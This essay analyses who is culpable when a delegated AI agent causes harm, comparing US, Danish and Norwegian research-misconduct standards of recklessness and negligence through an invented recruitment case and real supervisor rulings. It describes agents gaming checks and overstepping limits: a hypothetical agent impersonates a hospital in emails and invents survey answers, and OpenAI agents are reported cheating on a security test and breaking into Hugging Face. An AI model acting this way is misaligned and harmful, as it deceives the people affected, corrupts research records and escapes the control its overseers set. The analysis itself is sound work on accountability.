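# Assigning culpability for harm caused by delegated AI agents

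## The question and the order in which to answer it

People have long delegated tasks to students, assistants and contractors. They now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or computer code, without a person approving each step. When an agent causes harm that nobody ordered, somebody has to decide whether the person who set the task deserves blame, and how much.

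The person or organisation that gives the task is the principal, and whoever or whatever carries it out is the delegate. Research misconduct bodies, the panels and agencies that decide whether a researcher broke the rules of the profession, have dealt for decades with a similar problem, in which a senior researcher publishes false results that turn out to be the work of a student or technician. More recently, these bodies have begun to rule on false work produced by AI systems. Their rules and decisions are a good place to start, though they do not cover every kind of harm an agent can do.

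### What the principal hands over

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to an AI agent as a transfer of authority in which the user lets a system carry out tasks on the user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) has a fuller definition of delegation done well, in which responsibility and accountability pass to the delegate along with the authority. The narrow definition is safer for assigning blame, because a panel has to find out whether any responsibility left the principal. Under the fuller definition it always does, so using that definition would decide the case before the panel had looked at the facts.

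A principal can give an agent more or less authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adapts the contract-law idea of delegation to software permissions. It distinguishes full delegation, where the agent acts for the principal without constraints, from scoped delegation, where the agent may use only some of the principal's powers or resources. Delegation can also be conditional, so that the agent may act only when a stated condition holds. An agent may also pass part of its authority to another agent, which makes it harder to track who allowed what.

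How much commercial agents do without approval has changed quickly. The ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025 asked permission before consequential actions such as sending emails, submitting forms or making purchases, Fast Company Middle East reported. Users could interrupt it at any point, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presented it as a collaborator that would take new instructions partway through a task. ChatGPT Work, released a year later, can act once, on a schedule or in response to an event, using a browser and the apps the user has connected. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI stresses that users choose which apps and data the agent may reach, how often it reports back and which actions need their consent. If approval is a setting like this and an approval step is missing, the principal chose that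 or at least left it unchanged, and a panel can ask why.

### The recruitment case

The following case is invented.

Dr A runs a research project that needs people to fill in a survey. On Monday she tells an AI agent with access to the project's email account to recruit 200 participants by Friday, and she sets no approval step. The agent sends 3,000 messages that claim to come from a local hospital, and 40 people reply with medical details. Dr A had read in a test report that the model behind the agent broke rules in 4% of test runs. A complaint about the messages arrives on Tuesday, and Dr A opens it on Thursday.

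Nobody told the agent to pose as a hospital. In the terms of *Overlaying Governance*, Dr A's delegation was scoped, since it covered one email account, but within that account it was close to full. Her instruction did not limit how many people the agent could write to or in whose name, and the agent could send messages without meeting any condition first. The facts also leave open questions that a panel would want answered, such as how many of the 3,000 messages the agent sent after the complaint came in, and which rules the model had broken in the tests.

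The task is realistic. AI Village, a project that sets AI agents to work together on open-ended goals, told a group of agents running on 2025 models to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Each agent had its own computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat. *Research Robots*, AI Village's account of the project, reports that they recruited 39 participants in 30 hours of work over two weeks but forgot to include the experimental condition. The mistake spoiled the experiment but deceived nobody. It shows agents reaching a target someone had set, the recruitment of participants, while missing a requirement so obvious that no one would have thought to write it down.

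Suppose that a human assistant had sent Dr A's 3,000 messages. The assistant would have known that the project was not a hospital. A panel would begin with the assistant, then ask Dr A what she had said, what she had checked and what she should have noticed. With an AI agent, there is nobody in the assistant's place. Misconduct bodies judge people, and they cannot reprimand a model or bar it from grants. The blame therefore falls either on humans, each of whom did something less than the wrong itself, or on no one. Philosophers call the second outcome a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it.

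Real incidents follow the same pattern. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees who reported sexual harassment. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that no one at City Hall had written code telling it to give those answers. MyCity could only give advice, but agents can act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This surprised the people who had made the agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, expects decisions to become even harder to trace, because one agent may split a task among thousands of subagents and leave no human able to reconstruct the chain easily. *Babysitting AI Agents* attributes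 such surprises to the breadth of an agent's authority, because a wider and more open-ended task gives the agent more room to depart from what its user expected.

### Cause, blame, liability and repair

The fact that Dr A set this going does not by itself show that she is to blame. No message would have gone out without her instruction on Monday, but the same is true of the company that trained the model and of the colleague, if there was one, who gave her the password to the account. Similarly, a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning causes a collision but deserves no blame for it.

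Culpability means deserving blame for an act or omission because of one's state of mind or lack of care. It depends on what the principal did and failed to do, judged from the principal's position at the time, so a principal can be culpable even when no harm follows. If the agent had happened to write 3,000 honest emails, nobody would have complained and no panel would have met, but Dr A would still have made the same decision, with the same knowledge, to let it run without an approval step.

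Liability is a legal duty to pay or repair, and the law often imposes it on people who did nothing blameworthy. An employer, for example, may have to compensate the victim of an employee's wrong simply because of the employment relation, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Much of the current writing about harm from AI agents concerns liability and does not settle who is to blame, though it can seem to. One example is the scheme that Weinstock has developed with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, which takes medieval English animal law as a model and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. Low-risk systems with a clear owner are Pomeranians, and the owner must correct their mistakes and compensate anyone they hurt. Riskier systems with an accountable owner are pit bulls and need closer regulation. Unowned systems are foxes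 if they do little damage and wolves if they may do a great deal. Farrar describes the medieval categories as practical methods for managing risk rather than moral judgements, which seems right. The AI scheme is limited in the same way. It would make somebody answerable for Dr A's agent, probably Dr A or her university, but it would not help a panel decide whether she had behaved badly.

The duty to repair is broader than liability because it applies even before a court has ruled. Once Dr A knows what has happened, she ought to stop the agent, tell the recipients that the hospital had nothing to do with the messages, and delete the medical details that 40 people sent. She ought to do so even if she was blameless up to that moment, because she, unlike the recipients, controls the account. If she reads the complaint on Thursday and does nothing, she is culpable for that new omission, whatever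 a panel concludes about what happened on Monday.

Treating these as the same question leads to mistakes. A panel that infers blame from liability will condemn people merely for owning a system. If it instead concludes that nobody owes anything because nobody was at fault, the 40 people who disclosed their medical details get no remedy.

### What research misconduct bodies are, and how far they help

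Four bodies matter most here. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was set up in 1993 and oversees research integrity for the Public Health Service, which funds biomedical and behavioural research. It works under a rule that HHS revised in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The Inspector General of the National Science Foundation (NSF), another large US funder, investigates misconduct in research that the NSF funds. The Danish Board on Research Misconduct, which replaced an older set of committees in July 2017, has a high court judge as chair and eight to ten researchers as members. It decides every Danish misconduct case within its jurisdiction, after the researcher's institution has reported on the facts. Norway's National Commission for the Investigation of Research Misconduct, at work since 2007,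 mainly hears appeals from researchers whose institutions have found against them. It can also open investigations itself, and nobody can appeal its statements, according to its *About the commission*.

Their practice is useful, first, because they judge individuals, and judge them by state of mind. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Assessing Intent in Research Misconduct Investigations* (2021) treats recklessness, knowledge and intention as points on one continuum, any of which is enough for culpability. Denmark and Norway set the minimum at gross negligence, a serious failure of care. None of the four punishes a false figure in a paper as misconduct if it was an ordinary slip.

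Investigators are also used to cases in which someone else did the work, or is said to have done it. *Rooting Out Research Misconduct* (Sacknovitz, 2020) lists among the NSF Inspector General's cases a professor who falsified figures, blamed students for them and invented a colleague. Excuses like these have given investigators practice at asking what a supervisor really knew. Since December 2025, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) has defined misconduct to include fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a person commits "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI tools. ORI's August 2026 guidance on generative AI creates no new rules but explains how the existing definitions apply, according to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*.

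These rules are limited by their subject matter. For the two American bodies, misconduct means fabrication (making up data or results), falsification and plagiarism. The lie in the recruitment case is about who sent an email. No one made up any data, and as far as we know the survey answers may be genuine, so ORI would probably have no misconduct case. The Danish Board would stop even earlier, because it requires an allegation about a scientific product such as a paper or thesis, and Dr A has not written one yet. Norway's definition, which the University of Oslo's *Guidelines for processing of cases* reproduces, is broader. It adds "other severe violations of recognized norms of research ethics" in the planning, execution or reporting of research, which could well include recruiting people under a hospital's name.

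Outside false research, then, anything drawn from these bodies is argument by analogy. ORI defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. To apply that definition to Dr A, a panel has to replace that risk with "a known risk that the agent will deceive people". This seems fair to the idea behind the rule, since indifference to a known danger is the same attitude whatever the danger. The analogy is weaker where ORI measures conduct against the accepted practices of a research community, which took a long time to form. There may be few accepted practices for running an agent with access to a mailbox, and a shopkeeper who runs one has no research community at all.

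### The order of the questions

Under the US rule, a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, a culpable state of mind, and proof that the allegation is more likely true than not. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) adds that an institution that finds honest error need not go on to examine the state of mind of the respondent (the person accused). A panel can therefore stop before examining every element, and one dealing with an AI agent can follow much the same sequence with some additions.

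The standard of fault has to come first because it can decide the result. Suppose Dr A read the test report, forgot it, and never thought about what the agent might write. Under ORI's definition, she was reckless only if she knew of the risk. A Norwegian panel could skip that question and ask whether she was grossly careless. Her conduct comes next, before her state of mind, because knowledge counts against someone only in relation to what they did at a particular time. The 4% figure is relevant to what she did on Monday, and the complaint is relevant to what she did later in the week. The other parties come after that. Their faults are separate from hers, and a panel that starts with the developer may never ask what Dr A should have done. Evidence matters at every step, but a panel can weigh it only once it knows what has to be proved.

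The questions, in order, are these:

1. What standard of fault applies, and how have misconduct bodies applied it to people who relied on students, staff or AI?
2. What did the principal do or fail to do, and what care did the task require?
3. What did the principal know about the risk, and when?
4. What did the principal mean by the instruction, and did that include or accept the harm?
5. What share of the fault belongs to others, such as the company that deployed the agent or the one that developed the model?
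6. Does the evidence prove the fault, and what response fits its degree?
7. If nobody was culpable, who still has to repair the harm?

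## The states of mind that misconduct bodies require

Every misconduct rule sets a minimum state of mind, and a respondent who falls short of it did not commit misconduct, however false the work was. From most to least culpable, the possible states are intention, knowledge, recklessness, gross negligence, negligence and honest error. No body uses all six terms. The American rules have no category of gross negligence, and the Danish and Norwegian rules do not use the word recklessness. Bodies also apply the labels differently, so one may call a person reckless whom another would call grossly negligent.

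### From intention to honest error

Dr A's case can illustrate each state of mind, with small changes to the facts of her Monday. The American definitions apply to her case only by analogy.

The Office of Research Integrity's state-of-mind guidance of May 2026 repeats the definition of acting intentionally as acting "with the aim of carrying out the act". Dr A would have acted intentionally if she had told the agent to write as the hospital because people reply to hospitals. The NSF Office of Inspector General describes intention as acting with a specific purpose, and advises committees that they need not prove a motive or an intent to deceive. Dr A would therefore have acted intentionally even if she had thought the pretence harmless.

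Acting knowingly means acting "with awareness of the act". Suppose Dr A never asked for the hospital's name, saw it in a draft on Monday afternoon, and let the agent carry on because Friday was close. The pretence was not her aim, but she knew about it. When someone else does the work, however, the definition doesn't make clear what "the act" is. If it were submission, every principal who submitted false work would have acted knowingly, since anyone who submits a paper is aware of submitting it, and nobody could be merely reckless. The act must therefore be the fabrication itself, or reporting something one knows to be false. Caron, Dohan, Barnes and colleagues (2023) read it this way in *Defining "recklessness" in research misconduct proceedings*. In their example, a knowing respondent took no part in misrepresenting the results but knew that a co-author's figures did not match earlier versions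 of the data.

A reckless person knows less than that. Dr A is reckless if she remembers the test report on Monday, thinks the agent might well impersonate someone, and starts it anyway without looking at any drafts. She knows of the risk but does not know that the impersonation will happen. All the bodies would call her culpable, but they disagree about whether she had to notice the risk.

Dr A is grossly negligent if it never occurs to her that the agent might deceive anyone, although she has given it a mailbox, a demanding target and no limits, and she does not open the folder of sent messages for three days. Almost any careful researcher would have seen the danger. She is ordinarily negligent if she reads the first fifty messages, finds them honest and stops checking, and the agent changes its wording at the sixtieth. A more careful person would have looked at some later messages too,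 but many conscientious people would have made the same mistake.

Honest error is the last state. Dr A approves the hospital's name because she misread an email and believes the hospital agreed to host the survey. The US rule exempts honest error without defining it. In 2023 HHS proposed defining it as "a mistake made in good faith", but dropped the definition from the final rule after most of those who commented on it called it unnecessary. The NSF Office of Inspector General considers the line between honest error and recklessness the most critical one, because it determines whether the person was culpable at all. Its chart of mental states has nothing between the two, so an American committee has to classify ordinary negligence as one or the other. Caron and colleagues group it with honest error, outside misconduct, which is the common understanding.

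### How the US rule came to require a known risk

The first US rules on misconduct in health research, from 1989, did not specify a state of mind. The 2005 version allowed a finding of misconduct only if the person had acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, but defined none of the three words. Institutions asked for definitions, and in October 2023 HHS proposed defining "recklessly" as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk for harm". It took the phrase from 2018 decisions by administrative law judges on appeals against ORI's findings, including Christian Kreipke's appeal.

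Under the final rule of September 2024, a person is now reckless if they propose, perform or review research, or report its results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Epstein Becker & Green's *Redline of Final Revisions to the PHS Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that specific research activities replaced "to act", the three named kinds of misconduct replaced "harm", and "indifference" replaced "without proper caution".

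Commenters had asked what "harm" meant and how "recklessly" differed from "knowingly", and several wanted examples that would separate careless from reckless supervision. HHS answered that it had tied the definition of "recklessly" to research activities and to the risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism to make it easier to apply to research misconduct. This explains the first two changes, but HHS gave no reason for adding "indifference", which may matter more to a principal than the other two together.

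Lack of caution concerns conduct, so a committee can judge it by comparing what the person did with what a cautious person would have done, whereas indifference is an attitude. Suppose Dr A remembers the test report, worries about it and adds "please be honest" to her instruction, but doesn't investigate further. Under the proposed wording, she would probably have been reckless because her precaution was feeble. Under the final wording, she can argue that she cared about the risk but dealt with it badly.

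The Office of Research Integrity has since issued nonbinding guidance on what a committee needs before it finds someone reckless. The committee needs evidence that the respondent proposed, performed or reviewed research or reported results, knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and acted with indifference to that risk. Evidence that the respondent departed from accepted research practice is not enough by itself. Evidence that the respondent should have taken more care is also not enough, unless the respondent knew there was a risk "under the particular circumstances". The regulation prevails if it conflicts with the guidance, but the two agree on this point.

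Before the final rule, Caron and colleagues suggested that committees ask whether the respondent had included false data without verifying it and had done enough to protect the integrity of the data. Neither question directly addresses whether the respondent knew of a risk. A committee could therefore decide both against a supervisor today without establishing recklessness under ORI's guidance.

Under the guidance, an institution may find that someone acted both intentionally and knowingly, but if it finds recklessness, it cannot also find knowledge or intention. ORI's practice used to be looser. When Caron and colleagues examined the 33 case summaries on its website in July 2023, only two rested on recklessness alone. For most of the others, they could not tell which state of mind ORI had found, because a typical summary listed all three with an "or". A committee that follows the new guidance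 has to decide whether a principal knew that the delegate's work was false or knew only that it might be, which is often the hardest fact to establish about people who delegate.

HHS applies the new definitions to allegations that an institution receives on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 text unless the institution and the respondent both choose the new one in writing. Two supervisors who did the same thing in the same month of 2025 may therefore face different rules, and only the new rule defines recklessness.

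### What other bodies ask for

The NSF Office of Inspector General defines recklessness more broadly. Under its guidance, a reckless person used materials without proper caution or showed indifference to the risk that they were false, and took that risk without thinking or caring about the consequences, "even if the subject did not fully realize the risk". The chart in the guidance places recklessness under a reasonable-person standard and labels it "no conscious awareness", although "not fully" might suggest that the person must have realised the risk in part. Only knowledge and intention fall under an individual standard, where the person's own awareness counts.

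The two American agencies ended up surprisingly far apart, even though both drew on the same judges. Caron and colleagues report that the *Kreipke* decision contains two formulas. The first is a "known risk for harm", and the second is indifference to the risk that materials were false, whether or not the person knew of that risk. The NSF guidance follows the second formula, which a later decision repeated. HHS proposed the first, but its final rule combined the two as indifference to a known risk.

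NASA's *Investigation of Research Misconduct* (2004) contains a third version of recklessness. Misconduct in NASA research must be intentional, knowing or "in reckless disregard of accepted practices", so the test concerns disregard of a practice rather than a risk. Caron and colleagues thought this narrower in theory, because a committee has to identify the practice, but they could hardly imagine a case that it would decide differently from the general federal rule. That was a fair reading in 2023, but ORI now requires a known risk, which makes such a case easy to construct. A researcher who knows that her field expects authors to check tables against raw data, but never does so, disregards an accepted practice even if it has not occurred to her that the table might be false.

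Denmark, like Norway, sets the threshold at gross negligence. Its 2017 act, available on the state's legal database Retsinformation, covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed "forsætligt eller groft uagtsomt" (intentionally or with gross negligence). In a letter about the bill, published on eu.dk, the minister explained that both terms were to have their usual meaning in Danish law. This kept the fault requirement relatively high, but the minister also wanted gross cases of sloppiness to count because the system is meant to protect the credibility of research.

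The Danish Board's decisions fit that description. Its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, 2026), includes the case of a doctoral candidate whose thesis came with a falsified co-author declaration. The Board accepted that someone had manipulated research material but cleared the candidate, who neither knew nor had reason to believe that the other first author saw their shares of the work differently, and who had tried several times to reach that person. If only actual knowledge counted, the Board would not have needed to mention reason to believe. In several other cases, it found that the respondent had acted "at least" with gross negligence, which let it avoid choosing between categories, a choice ORI now requires.

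The Model Penal Code, a template for American state criminal codes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, has influenced much of the thinking about recklessness. Under the Code, a person is reckless who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and, in doing so, grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave. Only the conscious disregard concerns the person's own state of mind. Unlike under ORI's standard, recklessness under the Code also depends on how large the risk was and whether there was a good reason to take it. That helps with delegation, since every principal knows that delegates sometimes get things wrong. A 4% chance that an agent breaks a rule might be justifiable when the agent is sorting a researcher's own files but not when it is writing to 3,000 strangers.

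| Body | Lowest state of mind that counts | How the body describes it | Must the person have noticed the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Research Integrity, rule of 2024 | Recklessness | Indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | Yes |
| NSF Office of Inspector General, guidance of 2021 | Recklessness | Lack of proper caution, or indifference to the risk that materials are false | No |
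| NASA, rule of 2004 | Recklessness | Reckless disregard of accepted practices | The rule does not mention risk; the disregard is of a practice |
| Danish Board on Research Misconduct, act of 2017 | Gross negligence | Usual meaning in Danish law, including gross sloppiness | No; reason to believe can be enough |
| Norway's National Commission | Gross negligence | A serious failure of care | No |
| Model Penal Code, 1962 | Recklessness, for most offences that name no mental state | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Yes |

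### A principal who never thought about it

The misconduct bodies all deal with invented data, so an example involving it allows a fair comparison of their rules. Suppose that Dr A's agent also gathers the survey answers into a table. Seventeen participants stopped halfway, and the agent invents the rest of their answers. Dr A puts the table into a paper and submits it. In this version she has read no test report, nobody has warned her, and she never asks herself whether the figures might be false. She could have checked the table against the raw responses in ten minutes.

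ORI could not call her reckless, because recklessness requires indifference to a known risk, and she reported the fabricated results without knowing of a risk that they were fabricated. Her failure to open the raw responses may well have departed from accepted practice, but ORI itself says that such a departure does not settle the matter. If the case again includes the test report, the committee has to decide whether reading about broken rules in 4% of test runs amounts to knowing of a risk of invented survey answers.

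Under the NSF guidance she is probably reckless. She used the materials without proper caution and without thinking about the consequences, and the guidance does not excuse her for failing to realise the risk. To avoid that finding, she would have to show that a reasonable researcher would also have trusted the table. If a laboratory had grants from both funders, they could judge the same omission differently.

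Under NASA's rule, the result depends on her field. The rule applies to her if authors in that field are expected to check a delegate's table against the source, and she knew this but skipped the check. If nobody has yet settled how to check an agent's data entry, she had no practice to disregard.

A Danish or Norwegian panel would ask how serious the omission was. A finding of gross negligence seems likely, because these were the paper's main data and checking them would have taken little time. It would be much less likely if the table had come from software that her department had tested and used for years. The Danish Board (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) would also ask whether the fabrication mattered to the research. In 2025 it found that a doctoral thesis had plagiarised text in 38 places with at least gross negligence, but it did not find misconduct because the copied passages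 were mainly in a background chapter. It would not excuse invented answers in a results table on that ground.

Under the Model Penal Code, she was not reckless, because she did not consciously disregard a risk. She might be negligent under the Code if she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and her failure to see it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. This standard is close to gross negligence in Danish law. A panel that takes the word "negligent" from one system and the threshold from another could clear or condemn her by accident.

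### Should the test be subjective or objective?

A subjective standard asks what this particular person noticed. An objective one asks what a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed.

The main argument for the subjective standard is that a finding of recklessness is so serious. It puts a supervisor in the same category as someone who made up the data, and a supervisor who never saw a risk did not choose to take it. Committees seem to take this seriously. Caron and colleagues, who include lawyers who advise universities on such cases, say that in their experience committees are reluctant to call a supervisor reckless even when they have direct evidence of serious and persistent failures. Hindsight could also distort an objective standard. A committee that knows seventeen sets of answers were invented will easily believe that any careful colleague would have checked them.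 Where practice for supervising AI agents is still unsettled, committee members may base the "reasonable researcher" on their own habits.

However, the subjective standard gives principals a reason to stay ignorant. If Dr A reads test reports, opens drafts and asks colleagues how agents fail, she gains knowledge that may later make her reckless. She is safer if she reads nothing, unless a panel can show that she avoided the facts on purpose. This is a poor incentive for people who delegate, since much of the appeal of delegating is not having to think about the work. Readers of her paper are also misled just as much either way, and the Danish minister's argument about the credibility of research applies whatever her state of mind. Whether inattention can deserve moral blame is a separate question, which belongs in the discussion of what the principal knew.

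For delegated work, the incentive argument seems the stronger of the two, though it supports an objective test only for serious failures. If Dr A read fifty messages and missed the sixtieth, a misconduct finding isn't needed to discourage that kind of lapse. In US securities law, several courts draw the line by treating conduct as reckless if it departs extremely from ordinary care and the danger of misleading people was either known to the defendant or "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it". Under that test, Dr A's thoughtlessness would not protect her if the seventeen invented sets of answers were word for word the same, but it would if they looked like all the others.

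Another option is to keep the subjective test for misconduct and create a lesser charge beneath it. Caron and colleagues raise this as a more radical option that would require a change in the regulations. A separate finding of grossly negligent failure to supervise or to verify research would let a committee censure a supervisor without classing her with people who falsify data. Universities can already do something similar under their own professional standards, because the US rule does not limit how they handle conduct outside its definition. Denmark has a comparable arrangement for what it calls questionable research practice, and in 2025 the Board passed five cases back to institutions on that ground. Caron and colleagues admit that, without a very narrow definition, a new federal charge could invite allegations of nothing worse than poor supervision, and the committees that would hear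 them are already overstretched.

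## Supervisors judged for the work of students and staff

According to *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings*, supervisors accused over someone else's false data tend to argue that they did not know about the problem and could not reasonably have found it. A principal whose AI agent has caused harm will probably argue much the same. Misconduct bodies have heard this defence many times, and their rulings are a better guide to what a panel will hold against someone than their definitions are. Some of the rulings, though, rest on a broader idea of recklessness than the one HHS adopted in 2024.

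### Reporting someone else's data

Frank Sauer, a biochemist at the University of California at Riverside, submitted seven grant applications and published three papers that contained falsified images. Some images appeared as the results of more than one experiment. Sauer admitted this and admitted assembling the figures in his manuscripts. He disputed only who had altered the images, and his explanation kept changing. He told his university that the causes were honest error and distortion from converting images for publication. On appeal, he produced an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to have ruined his work in revenge for a lost job. Later he submitted a statement from a man whose group had supposedly sabotaged German scientists to end gene technology. The notarial company whose seal was on the statement thought the seal and signature were probably forged.

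Judge Leslie Rogall decided the case without a hearing in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Recommended Decision Granting Summary Judgment* (2017). A judge can do this only if one side would lose even on its own version of the disputed facts, so Rogall assumed that the sabotage had happened. Rogall still ruled against Sauer because he had reported the data, "thereby adopting the data, and its flaws, as his own", and had not made sure that his papers and applications were free of falsification. Rogall recommended barring him for five years from advising the Public Health Service and notifying a journal that one paper needed retraction or correction.

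Rogall's view of what counts as the act is a slightly generous reading of the 2005 rule. The rule defined fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", which could mean that the same person has to do both, and its definition of falsification does not mention reporting. Rogall's reading is still the sensible one, because otherwise anyone could safely publish false data that somebody else had made. The 2024 rule also fits this reading, since its definition of recklessness covers reporting results.

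Rogall's finding of recklessness would need different grounds today. He called Sauer reckless because Sauer had repeatedly reported false data, and because the flaws "should have been apparent" if he had reviewed it with care. That test asks what a careful person would have seen, whereas ORI would now have to prove that Sauer himself knew of a risk of falsification. It had little evidence of that on the facts Rogall assumed, in which saboteurs had deceived Sauer. The anonymous complaint that started the affair arrived in October 2011, after the last of the papers and applications. ORI could ask a judge to infer knowledge from the repeated use of the same images under new labels in figures that Sauer had assembled himself. That seems a fair inference, but a judge who decides without a hearing has to draw inferences in the respondent's favour. Sauer would probably still lose today, but the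 case would take longer.

A judge had taken a similar line in 2011, calling Dr Bois's failure to review all his laboratory notes before reporting results "certainly reckless". Her decision did not depend on this, because she also found that at least some of his misconduct was knowing and intentional. Bois had left out contrary results from February, and had reported a December experiment that lacked a control and had not produced the results he gave. A federal court returned the case to HHS on procedural grounds in 2012 but thought a finding of at least recklessness reasonable, and the parties then settled. The judge's remark about laboratory notes applies poorly to delegated work, because Bois was answerable for his own notes and presumably had once known what they said, whereas a supervisor may first learn of an experiment from a draft.

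Dr A's table with seventeen invented sets of answers clearly fits Rogall's view of the act, because she put it into a paper and submitted it. The 3,000 emails fit it less well, because she never read them or put her name to them, and so never adopted them. A panel that wants to hold her responsible for the emails has to look at how she set the agent up and left it running.

### What Kreipke knew about his laboratory

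In 2018 another judge upheld ORI's finding that Christian Kreipke had recklessly "caused or permitted" 23 instances of misconduct. The instances appeared in three grant applications, two articles and two posters. Kreipke was the first listed author of the articles and posters. Caron and colleagues find two tests in the decision.

Under the objective test, a researcher who includes data or images without validating them has failed to take proper care and has shown indifference to the risk that they are false. The subjective test depends on what the individual researcher knew. When Kreipke joined the laboratory he later led, he knew that it was disorganised and kept poor records. He also knew that almost everyone who worked there had access to all the computers and notebooks. He was therefore reckless to assume that the material in his publications was reliable.

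Caron and colleagues first describe either test as enough, then summarise the decision as requiring both a lack of care and indifference to the risk. This ambiguity made little difference to Kreipke, who failed both tests, but it would matter under the 2024 rule. Failure to validate could not support a finding by itself under that rule, because it does not show that the person knew of any risk.

Knowledge of a disordered laboratory could support a finding of recklessness if ORI proved that the disorder amounted to a known risk of falsification. Poor records alone would be weak evidence, since a badly kept notebook can contain good results. Open access to everyone's files is stronger evidence, because anyone could have altered the data and it would have been hard to find out who. ORI seems to have relied partly on missing data again in 2023, when it found that Andrew Dannenberg had recklessly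 reported reused and relabelled images in sixty figure panels across twelve papers. In its summary, ORI noted the "absence of reliable image and numerical data" but did not explain why it considered him reckless.

Kreipke's case is the more useful of the two for AI agents because it focuses on the conditions in which the delegate worked. A principal who knows that an agent keeps no log, or that half the department can change its instructions, is in much the same position as Kreipke. Dr A, by contrast, learned something from the test report about the model in general, but nothing about how it was behaving in her project.

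### Four files from the National Science Foundation

At the NSF, the Inspector General investigates and recommends, but the agency itself decides. In one case they disagreed about the supervisors.

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* in case A06110054 concerns a doctoral student and two senior researchers. One was her dissertation adviser, and the other supervised her after the adviser moved to another university. The three published a paper whose claims her notebooks did not support. The only control experiment recorded in her notebooks before submission contradicted one of the claims. The adviser had his students write weekly reports but did not check her notebooks for the paper. The other supervisor told investigators, "I tend to believe my students and postdocs when they tell me something."

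Their university found that the paper contained falsified conclusions and that the second supervisor was mainly responsible. It did not find anyone guilty of misconduct, because a majority of its committee thought he had been careless rather than reckless. The committee considered him careless partly because he had not consulted an expert. But the Inspector General discovered that he had consulted one, between submission and publication, and that the expert had expressed reservations about a central claim.

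The Inspector General concluded in 2013 that the student and her two supervisors had all been reckless. The student's own notebooks contradicted the paper, so she more likely than not knew it was wrong. The supervisors had not shown "the care of reasonable mentors". They kept repeating the claims in later papers without opening the notebooks, even after investigations had begun.

NSF rejected this in May 2015. It agreed that the three had departed from accepted practice, and listed poor oversight of less experienced team members among their failings. But it did not think the evidence proved a culpable state of mind, so it decided that none of them had committed misconduct. NSF quoted a law dictionary, in which a reckless person "foresees the possibility and consciously takes the risk". The Inspector General had called recklessness "akin to gross-negligence" and measured the supervisors against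 a reasonable mentor. Two parts of the same agency had applied different standards, one subjective and one objective, and the difference probably helped decide the case. So NSF may not always agree with the Inspector General's 2021 guidance, under which a person can be reckless without conscious awareness.

ORI's present rule might even lead to different findings for the two supervisors. The expert's doubts are evidence that the second supervisor knew of a risk. The adviser had heard no comparable doubts before publication, so he could be reckless only for the later papers, when he knew that investigators were questioning the work.

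In case A07100053, the warnings were much harder to ignore. A postdoctoral researcher claimed to have isolated several compounds from plants, and his mentor began publishing the results with him in 2002. The university later had two of his samples tested and found that they matched synthetic products sold by chemical suppliers. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum*, the mentor took no part in the fabrication when the data were first collected and reported, but he was at fault for what he did once people began to doubt the results.

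From October 2004, the mentor heard what the university's committee called a "loud chorus" of concern from colleagues, students and research associates. Another laboratory could not repeat the extraction, and when the postdoc was given blind samples, he reported finding the compounds in samples that contained none. In 2005 the mentor's own students failed to reproduce the work, and a collaborator withdrew from a grant because of concerns about the data. The mentor kept citing the results in papers and funding applications. The university found that he had been reckless. The Inspector General thought he had acted recklessly at first and purposefully by the end, but could not say exactly when the change came.

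His one good point in mitigation was that he took his suspicions to university officials in the spring of 2006. They told him to sort the matter out in the scientific literature. The Inspector General gave him little credit for following their advice, because he had not told them everything. He had also admitted, on a matter unrelated to supervision, to reporting that the laboratory used a pure compound when it had used a cheaper mixture. NSF found misconduct by both men and adjusted the sanctions after they appealed.

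The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* for case I-17-0092-O reports that a university received an allegation against a professor and a graduate student, and found that the professor had been reckless in allowing falsified data to be published. He then blocked the retraction. NSF found misconduct, but imposed most of the recommended restrictions for one year instead of three. It rejected his appeal, in which he argued that he had not even been reckless. His university also required him to bring experienced partners into proposals outside his expertise, which suggests that he had been supervising work he could not easily check.

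The adviser in case A11040023 had more reason for suspicion than any of these supervisors had at the start, and he fared best. In June 2010 one of his doctoral students admitted to fabricating data. The adviser, a fairly new assistant professor, gave him a second chance. When the student reported a good result that summer, the adviser asked another student to repeat it before a national conference. The attempt failed, so the adviser left the result out of his talk.

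In October the first student reported success again, and the adviser again had the work repeated. This time the second student made the compound, but he did not know how to run the instrument that measured how much of it had the desired three-dimensional form, so the first student ran it for him. The result was 99%, and the adviser put it into applications to the NSF and the National Institutes of Health. After the second student learned to use the instrument, he got 24%. When confronted with the difference, the first student confessed that he had been altering printouts with scissors and correction fluid.

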